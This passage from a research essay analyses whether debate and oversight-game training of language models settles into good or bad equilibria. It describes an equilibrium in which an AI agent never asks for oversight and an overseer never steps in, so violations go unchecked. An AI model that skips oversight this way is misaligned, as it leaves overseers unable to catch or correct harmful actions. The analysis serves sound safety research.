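These are averages over training, but a developer usually deploys the final model, which may have come from a bad phase of a cycle. Low regret also requires the system to explore enough to discover what reward honesty would have brought. When interests are not opposed, low regret may not help at all. For example, two answerers that are both always wrong but receive 0.5 for agreeing have no regret.

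### Where training has settled so far

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts. Language-model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. They found no such improvement for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. This suggests that training made the debates more useful to judges, but judge accuracy alone cannot show whether the debaters had reached an equilibrium.

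*The Oversight Game* reports a more recent experiment in which two models were trained to cooperate on oversight instead of debating. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight, while an overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. Stepping in can change the agent's action only if the agent also asks for oversight. The theory assumes that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player changes its strategy. Under this assumption, players who each try to improve their own payoffs are guaranteed to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

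That equilibrium can still be bad. If the overseer never steps in, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing else. If the agent never asks, the overseer has no reason to step in. We deduce from the rules that never asking and never overseeing is an equilibrium whenever each action lowers the payoff of the player who takes it, even if the result is disaster. Suppose a violation lowers both players' payoffs by 10, and asking or overseeing lowers the acting player's payoff by 1. The agent then gains by asking only if the overseer steps in more than 10% of the time, and the overseer gains by stepping in only if the agent asks more than 10% of the time.

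The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two 30-billion-parameter language models separately, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks that involved using software tools. They report that safety violations fell. The models evidently avoided the bad equilibrium at least some of the time, which fits the calculation if the agent asked and the overseer oversaw often enough at the start. But success from favourable starting points does not rule out bad equilibria.

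These experiments don't distinguish a bad equilibrium from a failure to converge, and neither do the language-model experiments by Kirchner and colleagues or by Qiu and colleagues. A developer could test for this by training each system further in turn while keeping the others frozen, as Anil and colleagues did with their prover. If any system's reward rises a lot, training had not reached an equilibrium. If no system's reward rises much and the verdicts are still wrong, the systems are probably in a bad approximate equilibrium, unless the extra training missed a better strategy. The developer could then restart training from a more honest starting point with the same rewards. If the systems stay honest, training under the protocol can settle into either good or bad behavior, depending on where it starts.
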